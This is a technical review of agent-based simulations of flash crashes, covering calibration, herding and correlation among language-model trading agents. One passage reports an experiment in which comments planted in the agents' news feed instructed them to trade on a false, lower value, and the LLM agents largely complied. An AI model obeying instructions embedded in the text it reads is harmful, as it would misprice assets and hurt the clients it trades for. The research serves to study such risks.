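| Long-term sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |

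The team scaled this population down to 1/32 of its size. That would have left half a high-frequency trader, so they used several slower ones whose orders together arrived about every half second. These traders acted partly at random but, as in the regulators' data, tended to buy when the order book held more offers to buy and to sell when it held more offers to sell.

The simulated prices resembled real ones, and Paddrik and colleagues reported that their experiments confirmed the leading explanation of the crash. Veryzhenko and Oriol, in *Post Flash Crash Recovery*, summarise the finding as a "hot potato" effect caused by high-frequency traders quickly passing the same contracts around. This confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because the types of trader came from studies of the crash itself and the high-frequency traders already tended to follow the crowd. The model shows that the proposed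 mechanism could produce a crash, but other mechanisms might do so too.

Bookstaber and Paddrik wrote their 2015 model for the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, to study why liquidity that is plentiful on ordinary days disappears in a crisis. An example run had 250 traders who wanted to deal quickly, five market makers and 25 slower investors who bought when the price fell below its starting value. To create a crisis, the researchers raised the chance that a quick trader's order was a sale from 50 to 60 percent until net sales reached a set amount.

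At first the price fell in proportion to the amount sold. Beyond a certain point it fell more and more steeply, and the outcome became much less predictable. When sales were small, about 2 percent of a normal day's volume, the number of market makers had the most influence on the price. In a heavy sell-off, the number of slow investors mattered more. An analyst who measures only ordinary days could therefore count the market makers and wrongly conclude that a market has enough buyers for a heavy sell-off. But the slow investors in this model always believe that the asset is worth its starting price, so any recovery is partly a result of that assumption.

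*The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018) used the Bank of England model to test whether fast trading causes flash episodes. The model simulated one trading day (27,000 seconds) in sterling against the dollar, with only five agents: a value trader, a trend follower, a trader that bought and sold at random, and two market makers. In the basic version, the market makers acted every 3.6 seconds on average, the value trader every 6.7 seconds and the trend follower every 33 seconds. Prices stayed stable, even though some of these agents tended to make a fall worse.

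The researchers then made the trend follower and one market maker act more often, and flash episodes appeared. In one of them, a large random sale lowered the price. The fast market maker then cancelled offers and the trend follower sold, which lowered the price further. This continued until the value trader acted. Episodes became more common as the fast agents sped up. Speeding up only one of the two did not cause large episodes, and neither did a large initial sale without fast agents.

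The difference in speed mattered more than speed itself, which is useful to know when studying other populations of agents. The evidence is less clear on how much similarity between agents contributes, because the model represents each type with a single agent. Trading halts also made flash episodes rarer in the model, but Kårvik and colleagues warn that its agents follow fixed rules, while real traders might change their behaviour once halts existed.

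### What has followed

Later models added detail. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) simulated E-mini trading by the millisecond. According to Choi and Choi, the simulated crash depended on how much market makers could hold, how aggressively the large seller sold and how soon value traders reacted. They say vanishing liquidity was a more important cause than the size of the order. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) found that detailed order-book data could signal a likely flash crash about a minute ahead, which is long enough for an automatic safeguard to respond but too short for most people.

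Novotny's second paper challenges the emphasis on market makers. It connects a stressed market to a calm one through market makers that trade in both. As the stress grew, the number active in the calm market fell from ten to about 6.5 on average, but that market stayed calm because other traders kept posting offers around a fundamental value, which refilled the book. When Novotny made these offers follow the current price instead, forced selling could keep the book one-sided, whether or not the neighbouring market was under stress.

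This seems to conflict with the Bank of England model, in which the fast market maker's withdrawal was essential. The results probably differ because Novotny's market had a constant supply of offers based on value, while the Bank's had one value trader that acted only occasionally. In both models, as in Bookstaber and Paddrik's, the market recovers because someone has a sound estimate of what the asset is worth and the money to act on it. Real investors may have neither during a crisis, so it would be wise to rerun any such model with value traders that lower their estimates as the price falls.

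Central banks now use agent-based models to stress-test banks, analyse housing markets and forecast the economy, according to *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), a review published by the Bank of England. The Bank of Canada has formally included them among its models. The review covers order-book models of flash crashes as research, but none of its policy examples uses one. Borsos and colleagues say it is still hard to choose behavioural rules, fit parameters when data are scarce and trace an outcome back to the behaviour that caused it.

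The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has started to build a model with language-model agents, together with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language-model and rule-based asset managers in the same simulated market and compare how they interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints. The researchers want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they will also examine how stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and explore ways to influence it. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report, and BIS still listed the project as ongoing in June 2026. Because its agents manage portfolios, the project may reveal more about correlated investment decisions than about buyers that withdraw within seconds.

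### Common construction errors

Many mistakes in a model produce plausible crashes, so they are easier to find with deliberate checks than by looking at price charts.

| Error | How it shows in the output |
|---|---|
| All agents share one list of random numbers | Adding an agent that never trades changes the results |
| Agents always act in the same order | The largest fall changes when the modeller lists the types in a different order |
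| A trade updates only one side's account | Total cash or total shares drift during a run |
| Agents see prices before they should | Trend followers make steady profits even when prices are random |
| A cap blocks trades in both directions | Holdings reach the cap and stay there |
| The price stays frozen while the book is empty | The chart is flat during the worst seconds |
| The recording starts too early | Thin books and crashes cluster at the start of runs |
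| The time step is too long | Halving it changes the size of the fall |

Novotny's procedure includes several such checks. Each market had to behave exactly as it did alone when the connection between the two was set to zero. Adding an agent that only supplied offers had to make the order book fuller, and adding one that only used them up had to make it emptier. In the longest runs, Novotny also discarded the first 20,000 of 150,000 events so that the starting conditions would not affect the results.

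Copying a published formula can also introduce errors. *The deeds of speed* describes market makers that lower their prices after heavy selling, but its printed formula subtracts a negative number, which would raise them. Another formula sets the gap between buying and selling prices to the smaller of two numbers, where the description calls for the larger. The simulated prices look reasonable, so these are probably misprints and not faults in the original program. Someone who copied them would get market makers that push against every fall in price, and might conclude that the market was safe.

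Using too few agents can also give misleading results, because one large account can dominate a run and random variation no longer averages out. Borsos and colleagues cite research by Hosszú and colleagues showing that economic models often need more agents than modellers had assumed. To check for this problem, a modeller can double the number of agents and halve each one's money, shares and caps. If crashes become much rarer, the smaller population was causing some of them.

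## Calibrating the model and judging what it shows

A model can work as its author intended and still resemble no real market. Choi and Choi separate three tasks that modellers often confuse. Verification checks the code, calibration sets the parameters so that the output matches measured data, and validation tests the model on something that calibration did not use. Analysts normally first check whether the model reproduces general regularities of market data, then fit its parameters, test it on unseen data and vary every assumption.

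### Regularities of market data

A return is the percentage change in a price over a fixed period. In 2001 Rama Cont listed eleven regularities that researchers had found in the returns of many markets. Modellers most often try to reproduce two of them:

- Returns have fat tails, which means that extreme moves are far more common than a normal distribution would allow. The chance of a return larger than *x* shrinks roughly as 1/*x*³, so moves of more than 10 percent are about an eighth as common as moves of more than 5 percent.
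- Volatility clusters. A large move in either direction makes another large move more likely, so turbulent days come in groups, although the direction of the next move remains almost unpredictable.

*Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) looked for all eleven of Cont's stylized facts in trades in the shares of 30 large US companies from October 2018 to March 2019. It found clear support for eight and none for the other three. A model that reproduces all eleven may therefore describe these shares worse than one that reproduces only those eight.

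Passing this check is weak evidence about crashes, because many mechanisms produce the same regularities. Fat tails, for example, can come from traders copying one another, forced sales by borrowers, or bursts of news, and a safeguard against copying would not help if news were the cause.

We could tell these mechanisms apart by studying crashes, but there are few to study. If a market has crashed twice in ten years, and crashes occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 40 years to one every 17 months.

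### Fitting the parameters

The method of simulated moments is a common way to fit an agent-based model. A moment here is a summary statistic, such as the standard deviation of returns.

1. Calculate a few such statistics from the real data.
2. Estimate how uncertain each one is, for instance by recalculating it on reshuffled blocks of the data.
3. Run the model several times with one set of parameters and average the same statistics.
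4. Measure the distance between the simulated and real statistics, and try other parameters until the distance stops shrinking.

If we ignore correlations between the statistics, the distance is the sum of

((simulated value − real value) / uncertainty)².

Suppose real volatility is 1.0 percent, give or take 0.1, and real excess kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, is 5, give or take 2. One set of parameters produces 1.2 and 5, so its distance is 2² = 4. Another produces 1.0 and 8, so its distance is 1.5² = 2.25. The second set counts as the better fit, even though its extremes are further from the real ones. Kurtosis depends on a handful of extreme days and can only be estimated imprecisely, so the method gives it little weight and the fit depends mostly on calm days.

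Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, showed that a good fit to market prices can be weak evidence of how traders behave. Their order-book model reproduced fat tails and clustered volatility. They used two search methods to fit ten parameters to a week of minute-by-minute prices for one share in Johannesburg. Trend followers reacted 17 times as strongly to the last price change in one method's best parameter set as in the other's, while value traders reacted less than a third as strongly to mispricing. Yet both sets matched the average and spread of the real prices reasonably well.

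Fitting ten parameters to only five statistics leaves plenty of room for such ambiguity, but Platt and Gebbie reached the same conclusion with four parameters. In a follow-up, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), they could fit parameters describing the market's structure, but not those describing the traders' behaviour. They suspect that realistic order matching hides individual behaviour, though the fitting methods may also be at fault.

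### Same calm market, different crash

The earlier loop-gain formula shows why this matters. In both markets below, each unit sold lowers the price by 1/N points, where N is the number of market makers.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units that agents sell per point of fall | 2 | 4 |
| Market makers | 5 | 10 |
| Loop gain on a calm day | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total after a first fall of 10 points | 16.7 | 16.7 |
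| Loop gain after three market makers leave | 1 | 0.57 |
| Total after a first fall of 10 points | No limit | 23.3 |

On calm days, an analyst cannot tell these markets apart by price alone. Their trading volumes differ because agents in the second market sell twice as much after the same fall in price, so the analyst should fit the model to volume and order-book depth as well as to prices.

Some parameters can't be estimated from any data collected in calm periods. If market makers never hold more than 200 shares on an ordinary day, a model that caps their holdings at 300 and one that caps them at 500 can produce identical output until a large sale arrives. The analyst has to get such limits from the agents' code, their instructions or the firms that run them.

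### Keeping every plausible set of parameters

Likelihood-free inference makes this ambiguity more explicit. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameters, and an agent-based model rarely has a usable formula for it. In the simplest version, the analyst draws thousands of parameter sets from a plausible range, runs the model with each and keeps those whose output is close to the real data. Newer versions train a neural network on pairs of parameters and simulated output, then use it to estimate how probable different parameters are given the real data.

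The analyst can run the same stress scenario on every plausible set. If the market survives under 70 of 100 equally plausible sets and collapses under the other 30, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether it is safe, though testing only the single best set might have seemed to show a clear answer.

The need for computation limits all these methods. Each search by Platt and Gebbie took seven to ten hours on a powerful desktop computer. According to *EvoMarket* (2026), the amount of computation rises sharply with the number of parameters and the length of the data. *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that a neural-network method was more accurate than older search methods on two market simulators and needed less computation.

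An analyst can check such a method by generating artificial data from known parameters and seeing whether the method's stated ranges contain those parameters as often as they should. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) cautions that this check tests each parameter's range separately and does not establish that the inference as a whole is accurate. The check also cannot reveal that the model itself is wrong, because the model produced the data.

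### Testing on unseen data

Few models of financial markets have been tested on data held back from fitting. Choi and Choi classified six well-known models and model families and found that only one, which forecasts whole economies, had been tested this way. The Bank of England's model of flash episodes had not.

A useful test for a model of sudden failure is to fit it to ordinary days, feed in the large order from a real crash and compare the simulated depth, fall and recovery with the record. The analyst should exclude the whole episode from the fitting data because volatility clusters, so other days from the same week would reveal much of what the model is meant to predict. With only one or two crashes to test, a model can also pass by luck, so it should also have to produce no crash on days when a similarly large order did no harm.

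### Sweeping parameters and drawing a phase diagram

A phase diagram shows the behaviour a system settles into under each combination of conditions. For example, a chart of temperature and pressure shows where water is ice, liquid or steam. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, argues that modellers should draw a phase diagram before fitting a model's parameters. To draw one, an analyst picks two parameters, runs the model with several random seeds at each point on a grid of their values, and records how often it fails.

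Bouchaud's example is Mark-0, a simple model economy in which firms hire when demand exceeds production and fire when demand falls short. If firms can borrow without limit, the economy reaches full employment when the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed is above a critical value, and collapses into mass unemployment when the ratio is below it. The model has about a dozen parameters, but this ratio and the limit on firms' debt largely determine which kind of economy emerges.

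Bouchaud calls a combination of parameters "stiff" if changing it greatly alters the results and "sloppy" if changing it hardly matters. In the loop-gain example, doubling both the agents' sales and the number of market makers is a sloppy change on a calm day, because the gain stays at 0.4, but the same change determines what happens after three market makers leave. An analyst who removes parameters because they don't affect ordinary days may therefore remove some that matter in a crisis.

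A steep rise on a coarse grid can be a true threshold, where the outcome jumps, or a crossover, where it changes gradually. Suppose one side of the order book is never empty when 40 percent of the agents are herders, but is empty 30 percent of the time when 50 percent are. If a run with 45 percent herders leaves that side empty about 15 percent of the time, the change is probably gradual. If the side is empty 0 or 30 percent of the time, there may be a jump in one half of the interval, and the analyst should divide that half again.

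Near a threshold, runs with different seeds tend to split into calm and collapsed groups with few in between, and the change usually becomes sharper as the number of agents grows. Another sign of a threshold is that a collapsed market fails to recover when the parameter returns to a level that used to be safe. Distinguishing a threshold from a gradual crossover matters because a crossover gives some warning as conditions worsen, while a threshold may give none.

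Bouchaud adds that Mark-0's rules are reasonable only while the economy is fairly normal. People and institutions would change their behaviour in a collapse, so such a model is better at showing how stability ends than at describing what follows.

### Herding in an order book

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. I* (Novotny, 2026) applied Bouchaud's method to the market of ordinary traders and herders described earlier. Ordinary traders place random orders around a slowly changing fundamental value, while herders place theirs around the current price. At a strength of 1.0, a herder that sees a strong rise almost always buys, but at 0.4 it buys at most 70 percent of the time.

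The sweep covered 42 combinations of herding strength and share of herders, with eight runs of 150,000 events for each. The table gives the percentage of events at which one side of the book was empty.

| Herding strength | 30% herders | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 14.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 22.2 | 28.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.3 | 19.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |

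Three of every eight runs served as the earlier control, in which herders traded in random directions and the book never emptied. So the book emptied in other runs because herders traded in the same direction, not because they had replaced ordinary traders.

Novotny varied the share of herders in steps of 5 percentage points and found neither a jump nor a split between calm and collapsed runs. The change is a gradual crossover, so the point where trouble begins depends on how trouble is defined. At full strength, one side is empty 0.5 percent of the time with about 32 percent herders and 5 percent of the time with about 41 percent.

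The effect persisted through several changes to the model. With 90 percent herders at full strength, the share of empty events stayed between 32 and 35 percent when the period over which herders measured the trend grew sixteenfold. The share was still 23 percent when herders followed recent purchases and sales instead of the price. The starting point, with 45 percent herders, was less robust. Spreading ordinary traders' offers over a wider range of prices cut the share from 13 to 7 percent.

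In the sweep, the average gap between price and fundamental value grew with the share of herders because fewer traders were left to place offers around the fundamental value. The wider gap was not a second sign of instability, since with 90 percent herders it was more than twice as large when they ignored the trend as when they followed it at full strength.

### What holds the market in place

The second paper by Novotny changes what ordinary traders place their offers around:

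reference = *a* × fundamental value + (1 − *a*) × current price.

Suppose the value is 1,000 and a shock has pushed the price down to 990. Traders with *a* = 1 still centre their offers on 1,000, which pulls the price back up. If *a* = 0, they centre their offers on 990, so nothing pulls the price back.

Novotny subjected the market to a burst of sales that left one side of the order book empty at least 70 percent of the time. With *a* = 1, the price returned to 1,000 afterwards, and the share of time with one side empty fell to about 4 percent. With *a* near 0, that share stayed roughly eight times as high as with *a* = 1.

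Besides the shared market makers described earlier, Novotny tested arbitrage, forced sales and other links to a stressed neighbour. None gave convincing evidence that trouble spread. When *a* was low, however, the margin of error was wide enough to hide an effect of several percentage points. The design also could not produce a market that is stable alone but destabilised by its neighbour's crisis, because lowering *a* enough to make a market vulnerable also made it unstable on its own.

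In the model, the order book began to empty when the share of herders reached 36 percent. Neither paper fits the model to a particular real market, so that figure is not a safe limit for any exchange.

### When the agents are language models

Language models have problems that rule-based agents do not, including sensitivity to the wording of prompts. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time when given a plain description of its character, but 23 percent when a more descriptive text conveyed the same character. Changes of this kind shifted cooperation by up to 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 8 for a DeepSeek model.

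Interaction between agents can amplify the effect of a prompt's wording. When GPT-5.2 played against simple fixed programs, the same change of wording moved cooperation by only 27 points on average. For DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. The analyst should therefore repeat the whole simulation with several equivalent prompts, not just test the wording on a single agent.

Model updates make results hard to repeat. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) used a DeepSeek model through a name that always points to the provider's current version, and did not record which version it used. Two batches with identical settings showed an overall effect in the same direction, but the effect was 30 percent larger in one batch than in the other. Nobody can tell whether an update or chance caused the difference.

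Running a fixed model on one's own computers largely solves this. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), such a model gave identical replies to more than 99.8 percent of prompts repeated weeks apart. For hosted models, *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises only mostly repeatable output for a fixed seed, and that Google's interface does not offer even that. But when replies are identical, repeating a run adds no evidence unless the analyst varies the news, the prompts or the order in which agents act. If real agents will receive updates, a test of one version provides little evidence about the next.

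A test on past events can be meaningless if the language model learned about them in training. A model that recognises May 6, 2010 may sell early and buy at the bottom because its training data described the Flash Crash, even though the analyst held that event back from fitting. The safest test uses events that happened after training ended. Otherwise the analyst can remove names and dates, rescale the prices and compare the results with those for invented price histories that have similar statistics. Even then, the model may recognise a famous crash by the shape of its price curve.

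Cost usually limits the number of runs. If none of 30 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. If each run has 100 agents that each make 200 decisions, 300 runs require six million calls to the language model for a single setting. Adding agents does not reduce the number of runs needed, because all the agents in a run share the same price history.

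### A Bitcoin simulation

Consulting the language model only before the simulation starts saves money. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, statistics from 66 sharp falls in Bitcoin futures between 2020 and 2024. The model proposed ranges for how aggressively four types of trader would act, how often they would cancel orders and when market makers would withdraw. One hundred rule-based agents then drew their parameters from these ranges.

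With the language model's ranges, 17.6 percent of 500 simulated runs crashed, compared with 0.8 percent when the ranges were broad and uninformed. Values from earlier research gave 15.2 percent, and the difference from 17.6 percent could be due to chance. Those values also produced fatter tails, although the tails in every version were far thinner than those of real crashes. By the study's measure, the tails from the language model's ranges were about 295 times too thin, partly because the real figure came only from crash periods.

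The same 66 events supplied the statistics in the prompts, the timing of each run and the benchmarks, so the simulation was not tested on unseen data. Each run also followed the phases of a real event, including the drop, so the simulation cannot explain what tips a calm market into a crash. Pham and colleagues did not check whether Mistral-7B had memorized the events. The use of market statistics in the prompts makes a particular day harder to recall, but the model may still have drawn on accounts of Bitcoin crashes in its training data.

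Pham and colleagues estimate that reducing "leverage amplification" would lower the crash rate from 17.6 to 13.6 percent, but they restrict their causal claims to the simulator. Their measure of leverage amplification combines the speed and acceleration of the price and includes no data on borrowing, so the result does not support a limit on borrowed money.

### Warnings, comparisons and forecasts

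A warning that a population of agents could fail in a certain way has to meet the lowest standard. The failure should appear across a wide range of parameters and under more than one plausible behavioural rule, and it should disappear when the modeller switches off the suspected mechanism. There must also be evidence that real agents have the features that cause the failure, such as similar loss limits. The model does not have to match a particular price history. Novotny's first paper meets the first two conditions but has no data on how many real traders herd, so it supports only a conditional warning.

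A model used to compare safeguards should also fit the available data, and the same safeguard should perform best in nearly all the parameter sets that fit. Choi and Choi add that agents must be able to change their behaviour in response to a new rule, and that the model should reproduce the broad effect of similar rules in the past. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. In a market simulated with language models, a safeguard's apparent success depended largely on the software around the language models. When scripted sellers replaced the language models, the safeguard created value only if sellers had a specific way of destroying value. Otherwise it moved value from one party to another or reduced the total.

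A numerical forecast, such as a 2 percent chance of a crash next year, has to do better on unseen data than a simple benchmark like the historical frequency. The events it predicts must also happen about as often as it states. This is nearly impossible to check for rare crashes, since true risks of 2 and 4 percent a year would produce about two and four crashes in a century. Bouchaud therefore recommends using such models to explore scenarios. Forecasts of everyday quantities, such as the price impact of a large order, are more realistic because an analyst can test them within weeks.

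## Testing whether agents for different principals act alike

Most of the simulated failures described so far depend on how many agents do the same thing at once, and modellers have usually had to assume that number. Wang and Saxena, for example, gave all 400 of their sellers the same pattern of behaviour. An analyst with access to the agents can instead measure how alike they are by recording what each would do in a set of invented situations, without needing to simulate a market.

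### The measurement

Two agents that both buy an underpriced share act alike, but they help the market by moving the price towards the share's value. The more worrying likeness is in what they do for other reasons, so the test has to separate the two. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a procedure for this:

1. Write scenarios that vary the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions.
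2. Show every scenario to every agent several times, and average the number of shares it buys, counting sales as negative.
3. Use some of the scenarios to estimate how many shares each agent usually buys per dollar of gap.
4. In the remaining scenarios, subtract the purchase that this estimate predicts.
5. For each pair of agents, calculate the correlation between what is left.

Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100 while analysts are gloomy. Agent A usually buys 1.5 shares per dollar of gap, so the prediction is 30 shares, but it buys only 10, leaving a remainder of −20. Agent B usually buys one share per dollar, so the prediction is 20, but it buys only 5, leaving a remainder of −15. Both agents push the price toward $120, but the analysts' gloom makes both buy less than usual. If their remainders rise and fall together in most scenarios, the correlation is close to 1. If such opinions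 affect A but not B, the correlation is closer to zero.

Ross and colleagues point out that the remainder can include sensible reactions to news and the effects of portfolio limits, so it is not always a mistake. Removing the correct part of each response also works better for studying wrong prices than for studying vanishing buyers. If a share's true value falls by a fifth, a thousand agents that rightly sell in the same second can still empty the order book. An analyst worried about liquidity should therefore also correlate the agents' whole orders.

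Testers should give each agent its client's actual instructions, holdings and loss limits, because these may make copies of one model behave differently. They should also include crash scenarios and measure the correlation between the agents' actions in them separately, because agents with loss limits of 5, 10 and 15 percent may act differently on an ordinary day but all sell after a fall of 20 percent.

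### Why a larger population may not help

If agents made independent mistakes, the mistakes would largely cancel out in a big population. Correlation limits how far this can go. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, which measures how widely it varies between scenarios, and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents. To find the variance of the average remainder of *N* agents, we add up the variance of each agent and the covariance of each ordered pair, then divide by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

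variance of the average = σ²/*N* + (*N* − 1)ρσ²/*N* = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term on the right shrinks as the number of agents, *N*, grows, but the second does not depend on *N*, so the variance stays above ρσ² no matter how many agents join.

The same formula gives the effective number of independent agents, the number of unrelated agents whose average would vary just as much. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

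effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.998 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent agents approaches 2 as more agents are added but never exceeds it. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68.

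Even a very small correlation between agents can matter in a large population. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a remainder with a standard deviation of 10 shares, and the market makers can absorb 2,500 shares, as in the small market simulated earlier. If the agents are independent, their combined remainder has a standard deviation of 316 shares, and they will practically never sell 2,500 more shares than they buy. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is 1,048 shares, and under a normal distribution they exceed the 2,500-share limit about once in 120 scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5, they exceed it more than a third of the time.

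A correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect by comparing two agents, because with 64 scenarios the margin of error for one pair is about 0.25 either way. A better method is to show each scenario to all 1,000 agents and measure the variance of their average remainder. With a correlation of 0.01, this variance is 11 times what it would be for independent agents, and 64 scenarios are plenty to reveal that. If each agent answers each scenario once, the test takes 64,000 calls, far fewer than a full simulation with hundreds of runs.

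### Seven models in 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues tested seven language models in 64 scenarios. They collected five answers per model in each scenario and compared all 21 pairs of models. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor, ρσ², was 0.010, so the average correlation was about 0.5. When they drew random groups of two to eight models, the variance of the group's average closely followed the formula.

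Averaging five answers removes some of each model's random variation, which raises the correlation. Agents that answer only once would have a lower correlation and a somewhat higher effective number. But the floor would be the same, because ρσ² is the covariance between agents, and independent randomness in each agent does not change it.

The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with a test of general knowledge and reasoning and with a ranking based on users' votes, and the trend was statistically significant on both measures. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

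The result about companies is weaker than the trend with capability. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The trend with capability also rests on less independent evidence than 21 pairs would normally provide, because each model appears in six of them, but research outside finance supports it. Ross and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models, found about 60 percent agreement on wrong answers, and traced it to shared architectures. That explanation fits poorly with the idea that a model's origin makes no difference.

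A higher correlation does not necessarily raise the floor, because more capable models may also have smaller remainders. If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the variance falls from 0.06 to 0.02, the floor drops from 0.012 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects work in opposite directions, but their evidence on capability covers only the correlation.

### The same agents with good and bad information

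Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds to find out how this similarity affects prices. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. Each market contained copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, mixed with traders that bought and sold at random. The models received a slightly noisy estimate of the value.

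With good information, the price followed the value more closely as language models replaced random traders. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for each point of mispricing. The agents' agreement helped here because they all pushed the price towards the right level.

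Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the models still followed the value better than random traders did. In the other, all eight claimed that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With these comments and only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

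The misleading comments included an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether agents misjudged the value or simply followed the instruction. If every agent obeyed completely, the market would settle 20 to 23 percent below the true value, since a true value of 100 is 25 percent more than 80 and 30 percent more than about 77. Still, a real agent that treats text in its news feed as an instruction would do the same damage.

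The experiment is less informative about sudden failures of liquidity, because its market maker always offered to buy and sell at prices half a percent apart, so sellers could always find a buyer. But volatility rose with the share of language models, even when the comments were neutral. A market can therefore have more accurate prices on average and still be more volatile.

The experiment also does not establish that more capable models make a misled market worse, since three models are too few to reveal a trend. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the wrong direction most often, but its volatility increased less than that of the other two.

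### Less herding than among people

Some of the best evidence that language models could calm markets comes from the Federal Reserve. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 percent of the time. One trader acts in each of eight rounds, and the others see whether it bought, sold or did nothing. A trader herds if it ignores its own signal and follows the majority.

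In one version, the price adjusts fully to what each trade reveals, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In another, the price adjusts slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes more profitable. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, all well behind current ones.

| Price adjustment | Decision | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
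| Full | Follow own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Full | Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Slow | Follow own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Slow | Make the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, traders mostly acted on only one of the two signals or did not trade. The models never herded in either version. The 9 percent that ignored their signals traded against the crowd.

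The models' written reasoning suggests that they avoided herding partly by ignoring useful information. Most considered only their own signal, so they valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Those trades were strong evidence of a high value. The correct estimate was 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was best either way. But the model planned to sell if its signal was bad.

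Hansen and Lee then gave the agents guidance on maximising profit, telling them explicitly in the prompt whenever following the crowd was the better choice. In the version with slow price adjustment, the agents now herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Describing an agent only as a professional trader trained to maximise profit did not make it herd, so the explicit advice caused the change. Amazon's model did not herd even with this advice, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75 percent of decisions.

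When agents serve competing principals, a firm that discovers when following the crowd is profitable has a good reason to tell its agent, even if the market would be more stable without the imitation. Herding also seems to have created more opportunities to herd. Following the crowd was the best choice in 37 percent of decisions before the guidance and in 82 percent after it, probably because each imitation added to the run of identical trades. However, Hansen and Lee (2026) point out in a revised version of the paper that the agents needed very detailed guidance, which would be hard to provide in a real market.

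The revised version also used the observed decisions to simulate markets lasting 100 rounds. Prices approached the true value faster when the traders behaved like language models than when they behaved like people, and an even mix of the two also did better than people alone. With guided agents, the median error fell to zero even faster, but the average error never did. In a few runs, misleading early signals led all the agents to herd in the wrong direction, so an analyst who looked only at typical runs would miss the harm from herding. After 100 rounds, the error was at most 0.13 in three quarters of the runs, but 99.99 in the worst, on an asset worth at most 100.

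Another test shows how agents can make the same mistake without imitating one another. Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours from neutral white and blue to red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of their usual meanings. Although the instructions explained the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. In a market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, every client's agent would have made the same error at the same time. An analyst should include a few scenarios in which familiar cues have unusual meanings.

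### Prices close to value, with exceptions

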